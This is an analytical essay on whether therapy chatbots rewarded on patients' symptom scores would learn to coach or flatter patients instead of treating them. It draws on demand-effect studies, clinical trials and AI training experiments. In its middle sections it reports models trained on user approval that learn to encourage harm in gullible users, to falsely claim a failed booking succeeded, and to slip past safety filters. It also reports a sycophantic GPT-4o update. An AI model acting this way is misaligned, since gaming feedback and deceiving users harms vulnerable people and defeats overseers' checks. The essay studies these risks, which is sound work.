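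Cues can also backfire. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some participants that the researchers wanted to confirm that players of violent video games are more aggressive, and told others that they wanted to confirm the opposite. Participants then chose how long to blast an opponent with noise. Among those who believed the researchers wanted to clear the games, people who played more gave longer blasts (a correlation of 0.18). Among those who believed the researchers wanted to incriminate the games, there was no correlation, because habitual players behaved less aggressively.

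These players were protecting their own image rather than helping the researchers, and patients also have images and interests to protect. A patient who needs a high symptom score to qualify for sick leave may resist any suggestion that they are improving. Another may feel that a cheerful chatbot isn't listening and report worse symptoms to make the point. A chatbot that told everyone they were getting better could therefore raise some patients' scores and lower others'.

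In their overview *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, the economists de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. But good design here includes trying to keep cues about the desired answers out of experiments. Training a chatbot on patients' scores tends to do the opposite, because it favours any cue that lowers the scores. If a cue works only on some patients, a chatbot that can identify those patients may learn to use it only with them.

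### What patients hold back

Patients have reasons to distort their answers that volunteers in an experiment usually lack. They may fear that admitting to suicidal thoughts will put them in hospital, and those who like their therapist may not want to say that the sessions aren't helping.

A study in the review by McCambridge and colleagues suggests that what patients report can change with the instructions and assurances they are given. Researchers told 12 adolescents with type 1 diabetes to report their blood glucose honestly and assured them of anonymity. A week later, the average level they reported was higher. The researchers thought the adolescents had previously understated their levels and now felt free to tell the truth. The evidence is weak because there were so few participants, and the rise could have been real if the adolescents took less care over their treatment once they no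 longer expected to be judged.

Constant concealment does not affect which policy earns the most reward. If a patient always understates their depression by 4 points, the 4 points cancel out when the reward is the change from baseline. But if the amount of concealment changes, the reward mismeasures the change in the patient's depression, and good treatment may well lead patients to conceal less.

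Suppose a patient's actual severity is 18 on the PHQ-9 scale, but they report 14 because they don't yet trust the chatbot. Six weeks later their severity has fallen to 15, and they now trust the chatbot enough to report it accurately. If the reward is the drop in the reported score, a chatbot that brought about this 3-point recovery and gained the patient's trust receives −1, because accurate reporting added 4 points to the score and the recovery removed only 3. It would have received 0 if neither the patient's depression nor their trust had changed.

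### Blinding and the PACE trial

Drug trials control for patients' expectations by blinding, meaning patients do not know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Researchers can in principle measure the effect of this knowledge by randomly assigning patients to a blinded or an unblinded version of the same trial. If the treatment looks better when patients know what they are getting, knowledge alone has changed their answers or their condition. Talking therapy rarely allows a blinded version, because patients almost always know that they are receiving therapy.

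PACE, a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, led to a long dispute over bias in patients' self-reports. Its researchers reported that patients rated their fatigue and physical function as better when they received CBT or graded exercise therapy, a programme of increasing activity, in addition to basic medical care. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial*, argue that bias in patients' answers probably contributed to these results. The trial was unblinded, and they say only patients in the CBT and exercise groups were told that their treatment was effective.

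Three of the trial's researchers, Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder, defended the findings, and Wilshire and Kindlon restate their arguments to answer them. The three researchers thought any bias would be small because patients answered specific questions about fatigue and function, not just gave an overall verdict. They also pointed out that other self-report measures showed a similar pattern, and that patients assigned to CBT or exercise had not expected more from their treatment at the start than other patients had.

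Wilshire and Kindlon reply that bias affects answers about specific symptoms too, and tends to push all self-reports in the same direction. They cite a 2014 systematic review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues of trials that randomly assigned patients to blinded and unblinded sub-studies. They also argue that the treatments themselves raised patients' expectations. The CBT manual, for example, told patients that nothing was stopping their bodies from gaining strength and fitness. On most of the trial's objective measures, such as fitness, the CBT and exercise groups did no better than the others.

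The critics' reply on specific questions matters for the PHQ-9, which also asks about one symptom at a time. Their point about expectations is also persuasive, because we can't infer from equal hopes on the first day what patients believed after months of a therapy that aimed to change their beliefs. The objective measures, such as the activity meters in earlier trials of CBT for this illness, are stronger evidence against the improvement in physical function than against the improvement in fatigue.

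Both sides also cite the long-term follow-up, when the groups no longer differed significantly. Wilshire and Kindlon conclude that the small self-reported benefits had gone. The trialists emphasise that scores in the treated groups had not significantly worsened, and suggest that treatment after the trial may have hidden a lasting difference. If politeness had produced the early gains and then worn off, the treated patients' scores would probably have worsened again. They stayed level, but this is only weak evidence for the trialists, because almost a quarter of participants had dropped out by then and those who remained were probably not typical.

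The two sides also disagree about the trialists' changes to their outcome measures after registration. Wilshire and Kindlon reanalysed the data with the original measures and found only weak evidence of benefit. Settling this dispute would establish the size of the reported improvement, but not how much of it was a change in answers alone. Both sides have a stake in the result, since the trialists had long favoured a behavioural account of the illness and Kindlon belongs to an Irish patients' association.

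### What a waiting list cannot rule out

Trials of therapy chatbots often compare the chatbot with a waiting list, so patients know whether they are receiving treatment. In the Therabot trial, 106 adults could use the chatbot immediately and 104 had to wait eight weeks. PHQ-9 scores fell by 3.5 points more in the chatbot group.

Comparing the Therabot group with a waiting list rules out some explanations for the fall in its scores. Scores also fell by 2.63 points among people who were only waiting, perhaps because people tend to sign up for help when they feel worst and would have improved anyway. Without this comparison, a researcher would have credited the chatbot with that improvement too.

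However, a comparison with a waiting list cannot separate the effect of treatment from the effect of knowing that one is being treated. Participants with access to Therabot spent about six hours with it on average and sent 260 messages. According to Psychiatric News, they formed a working alliance comparable to that of patients in outpatient psychotherapy. They had good reason to want the chatbot to have helped them, which people on the waiting list did not. Some people on the list may also have felt that reporting a recovery would make it look as if they no longer needed their place.

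An average demand effect, 0.21 standard deviations, would account for only about 1 of the 3.5 points, but an effect near the top of the prediction interval, at 0.89, could account for all of them. Scores were still lower in the Therabot group at eight weeks, which is weak evidence against short-lived gratitude as the explanation. However, participants still had access to the chatbot then and knew that the other group did not.

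*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Huang, Li and colleagues, combined 11 randomised trials with 2,220 participants. On average, chatbots reduced PHQ-9 scores by 0.46 standard deviations more than the control conditions did, or roughly 2.3 points. The confidence interval ran from a reduction of 1.02 standard deviations to an increase of 0.10, so the effect was not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.01, which is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero. They rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

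One early trial of the chatbot Woebot, with 56 people in the analysis, accounts for much of the disagreement between studies. Its effect was 3.3 standard deviations, or over 16 points on the same conversion, which is hard to believe. Huang and colleagues judged all 11 trials to have a low risk of bias in how they measured the outcome. That judgment is generous for any trial with a waiting list, because patients rate their own symptoms on the PHQ-9 and know which group they are in.

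### Removing the most suggestive questions

In *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, Wang (2026) tried to estimate how much of an effect on self-reports came from participants repeating what a chatbot had just told them. Wang asked 380 adults in China to recall a recent upsetting event and discuss it with an AI companion for three turns each. Half of them talked to a version that helped them name the emotion, look at the event differently and choose a way to cope, while stressing their own ability to manage. The other half talked to a version that soothed them, stressed that it was always available and encouraged them to come back.

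Negative feelings fell by 1.67 points after the coping version and 1.61 after the reassuring one, on a scale from 1 to 7, so a reward based on mood straight after the chat would hardly distinguish between the two. Every participant talked to a companion, so the experiment cannot show how much of this relief would have come with time alone.

The differences appeared afterwards. Participants answered questions about how well they could manage their emotions, whether they would need the AI to feel this much better again, and how much they intended to rely on it. They also read about a new setback and wrote how they would deal with it without the AI's help. Finally, they could choose between general written guidance and another reply from the AI.

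Wang was aware that some of the questions closely resembled the companion's own messages. A user who has just read that the AI is always there for them may agree that they would need it again simply because the idea is fresh. Two coders therefore picked out the items closest to the manipulation, and Wang repeated the analysis without them:

| Measure | Higher with | Difference in standard deviations | Reduction after removing the closest items |
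|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one can manage one's emotions | Coping version | 0.57 | 28.8% |
| Perceived need for the AI | Reassuring version | 0.97 | 26.5% |
| Intention to rely on the AI | Reassuring version | 0.65 | 34.2% |
| Quality of the written plan, rated by blinded coders | Coping version | 0.27 | Not applicable |
| Request for another AI reply | Reassuring version, but inconclusive | About 0.23 | Not applicable |

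The reductions apply to the adjusted effects on the original rating scales. The last difference is converted from the shares of participants who asked for another reply, which were 36.8% after the reassuring version and 27.9% after the coping version.

The method is too imprecise to establish that about 30% of the effect on self-reports was a report shift. Removing the items closest to the companion's messages may have removed genuine effects, because a real change of belief would show most on those items. Answers to the remaining items could still reflect a wish to give the right answer.

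It is more informative that participants' stated intention to rely on the AI differed between the versions by 0.65 standard deviations, while their choice to ask for another reply differed by only about a third as much. Chance could explain even that smaller difference. A single choice at the end of an experiment is a crude measure, though, and people may really intend to return without wanting another message right away. The written task does suggest that the coping version taught people something, because the coders did not know which version each participant had used. But participants may have just repeated advice they had read a few minutes earlier.

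### Whether people try to please a machine

Patients are polite to a therapist partly because the therapist has feelings to hurt. A patient who knows they are talking to software could reasonably answer with complete frankness. But participants in the Therabot trial reported a bond with the software, and patients may also think of the clinicians, researchers or company employees who will see their scores.

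The best test among these trials used a system much simpler than a modern chatbot. In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, So, Sekizawa and colleagues randomly assigned 1,187 Japanese adults to one of two online CBT programmes or a waiting list. Both programmes had the same six weekly lessons and the same exercise for questioning negative thoughts. In one, an animated character responded to what users wrote with sympathetic messages and matching facial expressions, and advised them on completing the exercise. In the other, the character kept a neutral face and gave replies such as "Uh-huh". The researchers told both programme groups only that the programme used "the latest technology", so users did not know which version they had.

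Average PHQ-9 scores did not differ significantly between the groups after seven weeks or three months later. If people report fewer symptoms to please a friendly machine, the sympathetic character should have lowered scores even if it had no therapeutic effect. Even people on the waiting list had no worse scores in this analysis, although they all knew they were receiving nothing. People with the sympathetic character were, however, more likely to take part each week, with odds 1.23 times as high.

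This result makes it unlikely that a sympathetic manner automatically produces a large shift in what patients report, but it is less informative about small shifts. Each group had just under 400 people, about the number needed to detect a 1-point difference if everyone answers, and the researchers had expected half of the participants to drop out. An animated character that comments on an exercise is also very different from a chatbot that remembers a patient's sister's name and asks about her wedding.

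Across the 11 trials in the meta-analysis by Huang and colleagues, chatbots that responded more to users' emotions had somewhat larger effects on PHQ-9 scores (0.63 standard deviations compared with 0.42), but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Even if the difference is real, it could come from better treatment or from users' greater wish to please the chatbot.

People may influence patients' answers more than software does. Users of the virtual coach Kai reported more effort after a human coach had written to them, though they may really have tried harder. A service that puts a clinician's name on its chatbot's messages might create some of the same social pressure as a message from a human.

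### How large a report shift could be

The experiments on demand effects give a rough range, if their effects carry over to a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5 points:

| Evidence | Effect in standard deviations | Equivalent on the PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants with cues about the expected result | Below 0.20 | Below 1 point |
| Average across 52 studies | 0.21 | About 1 point |
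| Top of the prediction interval | 0.89 | About 4.5 points |
| Direct requests for a favour, in some economic games | 0.23 to 1.06 | 1.2 to 5.3 points |

The conversion is approximate. Because the PHQ-9 asks patients how often they had each symptom, their answers may move less than a rating of current mood. The experiments also measured responses to a single cue. Over months of treatment, the effect could grow as the patient becomes attached to the chatbot, or fade as the encouragement becomes routine.

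An average across studies understates the effect that training could produce, because training favors whatever works best. In the meta-analysis, effects within the same study varied with a standard deviation of 0.18, or 0.9 PHQ-9 points, close to the 1-point spread assumed for the ten versions of a chatbot. If this variation comes from the wording of the cue and a chatbot can try ten wordings, the best would lower the score by about 2.4 points, compared with about 1 point for the average wording. In practice the gain would be smaller, because identifying the best wording from patients' noisy scores would take a lot of data.

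On this evidence, a shift of 1 to 2.4 points is plausible, and one of 4 or 5 points is possible but would need unusually favourable conditions. Both are smaller than the 6 points that coaching took off the patient's report in the 12-week example. If coaching in that example could take off at most 1 point, a week spent on it would earn the same reward as the week of treatment it replaced, and if the limit were 2.4 points, it would earn 1.4 points more.

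These calculations assume that coaching takes up a whole week. A chatbot could instead use one sentence, just before the questionnaire appears, to remind the patient how far they have come, without giving up any treatment. Even a shift of half a point would then add to the reward, and a shift of 2.4 points would be about as large as the average chatbot's advantage over its control group in the meta-analysis.

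## Experiments in which learning systems shifted their users

The argument's fourth premise is that if a chatbot could take 2.4 points off its patients' answers, it would learn to do so through training. The closest tests of this premise come from news recommendation and from language models trained on users' approval. Most used simulated users, partly because it is hard to justify training a system on real people to find out whether it learns to harm them.

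### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a program to recommend political articles to simulated readers. In each episode, the program made 30 recommendations to one reader, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A click earned a reward of 1. The discount factor was 0.999, so a click on the last article counted about 97% as much as a click on the first.

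The program had no direct information about anyone's politics. It had only a count of the articles it had recommended from each source and of the clicks they had received. The five readers started with these probabilities of clicking:

| Reader | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
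| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans designed the simulation so that the articles these readers received could influence them. Each time a left-wing reader received a right-wing article, the simulation multiplied their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averaged more than 1, and capped the probability at 0.75. Right-wing readers reacted to left-wing articles in the same way, while the centrist's click probabilities stayed fixed. The rule simplifies research findings that seeing a lot of content from the other side can make social media users more polarised.

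Polarising a reader can increase total clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong-left reader a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3 on that recommendation, but it raises their probability of clicking on each later left-wing article from 0.4 to 0.44. The gain exceeds the loss if at least eight left-wing articles follow. Over 30 recommendations, seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones produce about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for left-wing articles alone. If an episode had only eight recommendations, polarising this reader would not increase total clicks.

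The program learned a strategy of this kind. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the finished policy in 10,000 episodes with each reader. With left-wing readers, it spent most of the first quarter on centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks showed which way the reader leaned. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, although these readers seldom clicked on them. It returned to left-wing articles for the second half, and the readers clicked on them more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing readers and gave the centrist what they already liked. It went through the same three phases with readers who were not in its training.

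This is good evidence that an algorithm can learn a form of influence that benefits it only after many steps, without any explicit model of what people believe. But the simulation made that influence easy to exploit, because opposing articles never annoyed readers into leaving and their effect never wore off. If the factor had been exactly 1, the algorithm would have had no such influence to learn.

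The choice of algorithm also favoured the fourth premise. Q-learning estimates, by trial and error, how much total reward follows from each action in each state. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple version that provably converges on the best policy, so if the best policy was to polarise readers, training would find it. Commercial recommenders use versions based on neural networks, which have no such guarantee. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that polarising readers increased total reward under the built-in rule than that a commercial system would learn to do it. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest repeating the test with a neural network.

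Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the program with a simple rule that recommended articles at random for the first third of the episode and then kept to whichever source had done best. The rule earned a similar total reward, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising policy. They consider this more concerning because training settled on influencing readers when another policy would have done about as well. However, about three of the rule's ten random recommendations come from the opposing side, so the rule also polarises readers by accident and earns more reward as a result. This comparison therefore cannot be used to measure how well a program could do without changing anyone.

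### How a displayed rating changes people's own

Real people can also respond to a recommender's predictions. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether a predicted rating influences the rating a person then gives. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Some had first read that a recommender system predicted they would rate it 4.5, and others that it predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The average rating was 3.48 in the first group, 2.78 in the second, and 3.22 among people who saw no prediction.

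The prediction had about the same effect on people who read it after the episode, just before rating it (3.43 compared with 2.88). It could not have changed how much they enjoyed an episode that was already over, so the shift probably occurred as they chose a rating. This is closer to a report shift than to a change in taste, although they may also have come to remember the episode differently.

When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap between the two groups shrank to 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. People were therefore not simply copying any number they were shown, and a patient who trusts a chatbot may be easier to sway than one who sees it as an experiment.

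The second experiment raised or lowered a working recommender's real predictions by 1.5 points, which moved the average ratings of the two groups about half a point apart. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and each point of distortion in the prediction shifted their ratings by about 0.35 points. Responses varied a good deal between people, and a few tended to move away from the prediction.

Predictions may affect spending as well as ratings. In a related study of song purchases, described on Carlson School's *Shawn Curley* page, each extra star in the recommendation increased what participants were willing to pay by 10 to 15%. This is some evidence that people were not just being polite to the researchers, since offering more for a song could cost them money.

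The first two experiments produced gaps of about 0.7 and 0.5 standard deviations between high and low predictions. On a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5 points, these would be 3.5 and 2.7 points. But a chatbot rewarded for low scores would push in only one direction, so half of each gap, or 1.3 to 1.8 points, is a fairer estimate. This is within the plausible range suggested by the experiments on demand effects. The actual shift could be smaller, because a patient's count of bad nights may be harder to change than their opinion of a comedy.

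The researchers chose the distortions in these experiments, so none of the recommenders learned to distort people's ratings. The experiments therefore bear on the second premise, that answers can be shifted, but not on the fourth. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* points out that the error can persist, because distorted ratings contaminate the data a recommender uses for later recommendations. If a system predicts 4.5 and the prediction pulls a viewer's rating up from 3 to 3.5, the system appears more accurate than it is.

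### A language model trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the fourth premise with a chatbot that writes its own messages. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In most of the experiments, the same model also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

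The researchers trained the chatbot in rounds. In each round, they collected conversations with its latest version and treated the best-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They then adjusted the chatbot to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

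In the setting that resembles therapy, the chatbot received a description of the user's history, habits of thought and character, and a message about a problem such as drinking, gambling, violence or social isolation. It wrote a single reply, the user rated it and the conversation ended. The researchers generated 76,800 of these openings, so the chatbot could not succeed by memorising a few cases.

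At first, every user wanted to continue the harmful behaviour and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wrote that she was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being caught.

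Training reached this point even though the original model almost always gave appropriate replies in this setting, and so rarely produced a harmful one for users to reward. Williams and colleagues suggest that their method is good at detecting how small changes in an acceptable reply increase its rating. A slightly more indulgent reply gets a higher rating in one round and becomes the starting point for the next. Training had the same result with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

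In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as smoke for the first time. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead had a pleasant experience, which tended to raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and users took the risk far more often. This result depended on bad decisions feeling good, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

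Users in the therapy setting did not change in this way. They wanted to drink or gamble before the chatbot replied, and they rated the reply by the same standard afterwards. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in the person. Carroll and colleagues imagined the same failure for Charlie, whose chatbot encouraged the unhealthy patterns of thought he already endorsed. The experiment is strong evidence that training can produce replies that earn approval at the user's expense, but it does not test whether training produces replies that change the user.

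### Harm to a small minority

Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with two types of user, because many people who ask for help with a gambling problem would presumably give a low rating to a chatbot that told them to keep gambling. Some users were gameable, meaning that harmful replies could lead them to give positive feedback, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The others came across as independent and gave harmful replies low ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

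An invented example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and good advice 8. If the chatbot cannot tell them apart, encouraging everyone gets a higher average rating than advising everyone only when over 60% of users are gameable. If it can tell them apart, it gets the highest average by encouraging the gameable users and advising the rest, however few are gameable. When 2% are gameable, targeting them raises the average only from 7.94 to 8.02, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

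The chatbot also learned to treat gameable users differently without being told who was gullible. In further tests, half of the users were gameable. In one version, they differed from the others only in that their favourite colour was red instead of blue, and the chatbot learned to use this difference to target them. In another, gameable and other users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their later responses. In that version, it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the rest.

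That 20% reflects a second kind of harm, since a chatbot that guesses who is gameable will sometimes guess wrong. In therapy, it would then encourage a patient who had wanted to hear the truth. A real chatbot would also have more evidence than a colour, because patients in therapy describe their loneliness, their need for approval and their trust in other people at length.

### Safety training and filters

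Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this behaviour by mixing examples of safe and unsafe replies into each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they had little effect on how harmful the chatbot became. The examples came from general-purpose datasets, so they may have had little influence on how the chatbot treated a particular type of user.

In a second approach, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one in which the filter worked from a list of principles and one in which it scored harm from 1 to 5 and they removed conversations that scored above 2. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

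The filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations in the therapy setting. The chatbot still learned to give harmful replies, because the filter let borderline conversations through and training pushed the chatbot further in the same direction. This is a serious problem for therapy, where much doubtful advice is borderline. Telling a patient "You know yourself best" is reasonable in some cases but harmful when the patient is looking for permission to stop their medication.

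Filtering also changed the form of the harm. In one setting, the chatbot made bookings for users with a tool that always failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, but with one, it learned to talk users out of the trip or the show. These subtler replies got past the filter even though the researchers had given it access to the error and explained that concealing the error was deceptive.

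Standard tests would not have revealed the problem either. Two measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and a third measured toxic language. Training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding the safety data improved the chatbot's scores on some of these tests but did not make its therapy replies much safer.

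The likely reason is that the tests did not include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A language model acting as judge could recognise most of the harmful therapy replies when it read conversations like those used in training. But usually only the developer has access to those conversations, so an outside examiner would have to guess which patients to imitate.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. A supervisor in a therapy service who read them could be reassured about a chatbot that was doing harm.

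### The limits of the simulated therapy setting

These experiments provide little evidence about slow influence. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but training became unstable and the chatbot ended up no more harmful than when it was trained over only one or two. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective. Their prediction is reasonable, but their experiments did not test it. In the therapy setting, the users' wish to drink or gamble was also fixed, so the chatbot had nothing to gain from influencing them slowly.

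The simulated users are a greater limitation. A language model, instructed to act as a particular kind of user, rated the replies. The researchers claim only that some people would plausibly react this way, and they argue that a small minority is enough. The 2% figure is an assumption of the experiment, not an estimate of how many patients are gameable.

Williams and colleagues cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues, from the same year, as supporting evidence. It found that training on human feedback could lead language models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions. The models had no history with these judges, which makes targeting individuals harder. But the judges were trying to recognise correct answers, which is quite different from what a person seeking reassurance judges.

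The models were also small and, by 2026 standards, weak. This could bias the result in either direction. A stronger model may be better at identifying why it should not help a pharmacist steal, but also at predicting which users would approve of such help.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Training on approval contributed to a failure that reached the public in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

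The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including this one, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had also worsened it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

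OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account does not show how much the ratings contributed. But it does confirm that a major developer has used approval from ordinary users as a reward, which Williams and colleagues had only simulated in their experiment.

OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as the tests in that experiment. The model generally did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

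That decision is a real example of selecting on people's answers, which favours agreeable replies even if thumbs-up ratings are not used in training. OpenAI has since said it would hold back a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when such tests look good.

The sycophancy in the GPT‑4o update was unusually easy to notice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and that by the first Sunday the company knew something was wrong. If the update had flattered only 2% of users, the problem could have lasted much longer. OpenAI's account describes how the model behaved, but does not measure whether users' beliefs changed or whether those who felt validated were better or worse a month later.

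### Influence through a relationship

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes social reward hacking, a slower and less crude way for an AI system to earn approval than a single flattering reply. In ordinary reward hacking, a system raises its reward in a way that defeats its designers' purpose, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, the system does this through its relationship with the user. For example, a companion chatbot might make an emotional appeal to a user who is about to leave.

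The paper suggests that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither side intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against an outsider who is trying to exploit them. A patient who has grown fond of a chatbot and a developer who is pleased with its ratings would both have reason to think things were going well.

The paper also argues that research on AI persuasion may underestimate this kind of influence, because most studies measure the effect of a single exchange. That is plausible, but only studies that follow the same people for months can show whether the influence grows or fades.

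The replies a learning system comes to favour would depend on its reward. In Wang's experiment with an AI companion, the reassuring version improved mood no more than the coping version but made people feel a greater need for the AI. If that feeling brings people back, a chatbot rewarded for return visits might learn to reassure them.

### From approval to symptom scores

The therapy experiment applies most directly to chatbots whose reward is a rating of the session, such as how warm or understanding the therapist seemed. Patients give these ratings immediately, and the ratings measure much the same thing as a thumbs-up. A patient who wants to hear that one more drink won't hurt can reward the chatbot for saying so before the drink has had any effect.

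A symptom questionnaire makes this failure less likely. A gambler who loses their savings on a chatbot's advice will probably report more worry and worse sleep two weeks later, so a chatbot rewarded on the PHQ-9 would receive less reward. But measuring symptoms after a delay protects patients only against harm that shows up in their answers. It doesn't prevent a chatbot from coaching those answers or persuading patients that their symptoms are normal.

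Questionnaire scores also provide far less information for training than the simulated users' detailed ratings of every reply. The chatbot in the 12-week example receives one noisy number per patient. Suppose 2% of patients can be coached to lower their reports by 2.4 points and coaching does not affect anyone else. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a researcher who already knew which patients these were would need about 140 of them, half coached and half not, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Finding 140 such patients would require about 7,000 patients in total. A clinical trial of a few hundred people could not provide enough data to learn this kind of targeting reliably, but a popular app could.

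A chatbot can also exploit the timing of the questionnaire. In the polarisation experiment, the program gave up early clicks to make later ones more likely. A therapy chatbot could do something similar if it talked to patients before they filled in their first PHQ-9. An opening conversation that dwelt on a patient's problems might raise the first score from 16 to 18, and a reward based on change from baseline would then be 2 points higher for the same final score. Having patients complete the form before the first conversation prevents this.

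Users of Ash can track their PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores. If an app shows a chart of falling scores just before asking the user to complete the questionnaire again, the chart may lower the next score, much as a predicted rating lowered people's opinion of a comedy in the rating experiments. A chatbot that could choose when to show the chart would have another way to affect its reward.

Training does not always favour this kind of influence, even when it is available. The reward for Mel, the coach for smokers, was based partly on experts' judgments and favoured activities that build skills, so Mel's best policy left out persuasion. In the therapy setting designed by Williams and colleagues, good advice had no such advantage with gameable users, because it could not lead to a recovery that those users might later reward.

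Their experiment was also simpler than therapy. They could count harmful replies because they had chosen problems, such as theft and violence, where almost everyone agrees on the right advice. If a chatbot persuades a patient to expect less of a distant father, or to stop wanting a promotion, a judge who reads the transcript may not be able to tell whether this helped the patient or was merely an easy way to raise the score.

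## When changing beliefs and preferences is the treatment

Much of psychotherapy tries to change what patients believe or want. A developer worried about coaching and flattery could forbid a chatbot to influence either, but the rule would also forbid this kind of treatment. Suppose a patient believes that everyone at work despises her. A cognitive therapist asks what she has seen or heard that supports this, what counts against it and how she could find out, hoping that she will stop believing it. If she does, the change may lift her depression.

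Motivational interviewing, a style of counselling common in addiction services, aims to change what people want. It suits someone with conflicting wishes, such as a man who enjoys drinking but hates what it does to his family. The counsellor asks questions that lead him to state his own reasons for cutting down, and does not argue for abstinence. If his wish to stop grows stronger than his wish to drink, the counselling has caused a preference shift.

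Exposure therapy goes against what the patient wants at the time. A woman who is afraid of dogs agrees to stay near one while she is frightened, to learn that nothing terrible happens. During the exercise she wants to leave. A chatbot that always deferred to her current wishes would let her go, and she would probably be just as afraid the following week.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the same point about teaching in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A learning program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulative, even when it does no harm. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, and that people can consent to being influenced,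 as when someone asks a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

A chatbot can't avoid influence by saying little, either. If a patient remarks that her husband is right to read her messages, and the chatbot responds by asking how she is sleeping, she may take this as agreement.

### Patients' values and their therapists' values

A therapist can point to evidence when questioning a patient's belief about colleagues, but changing a patient's values is harder to justify. A 1955 study by the psychologist David Rosenthal compared the moral values of 12 patients, before and after therapy, with those of their therapists. The patients who improved had moved towards their therapists' values, while the others had not. Psychologists call this value convergence, or value conversion when only the patient's values change.

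The link with improvement has several possible explanations. Adopting the therapist's values may help, for example if an anxious patient comes to think that saying no to people is acceptable. Patients who get on well with their therapist may both recover faster and pick up more of the therapist's opinions. And if the rating of improvement depends partly on the therapist's impression, a patient may seem healthier partly because they now agree with the therapist. Twelve patients are too few to choose between these explanations. A study that small can detect only a very strong link, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

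*Values in Psychotherapy*, a 1996 review, reports that treatment tends to go well when the values of patient and therapist are similar but not identical. That similarity may have existed before treatment, so the finding isn't evidence that patients benefit from adopting their therapist's values.

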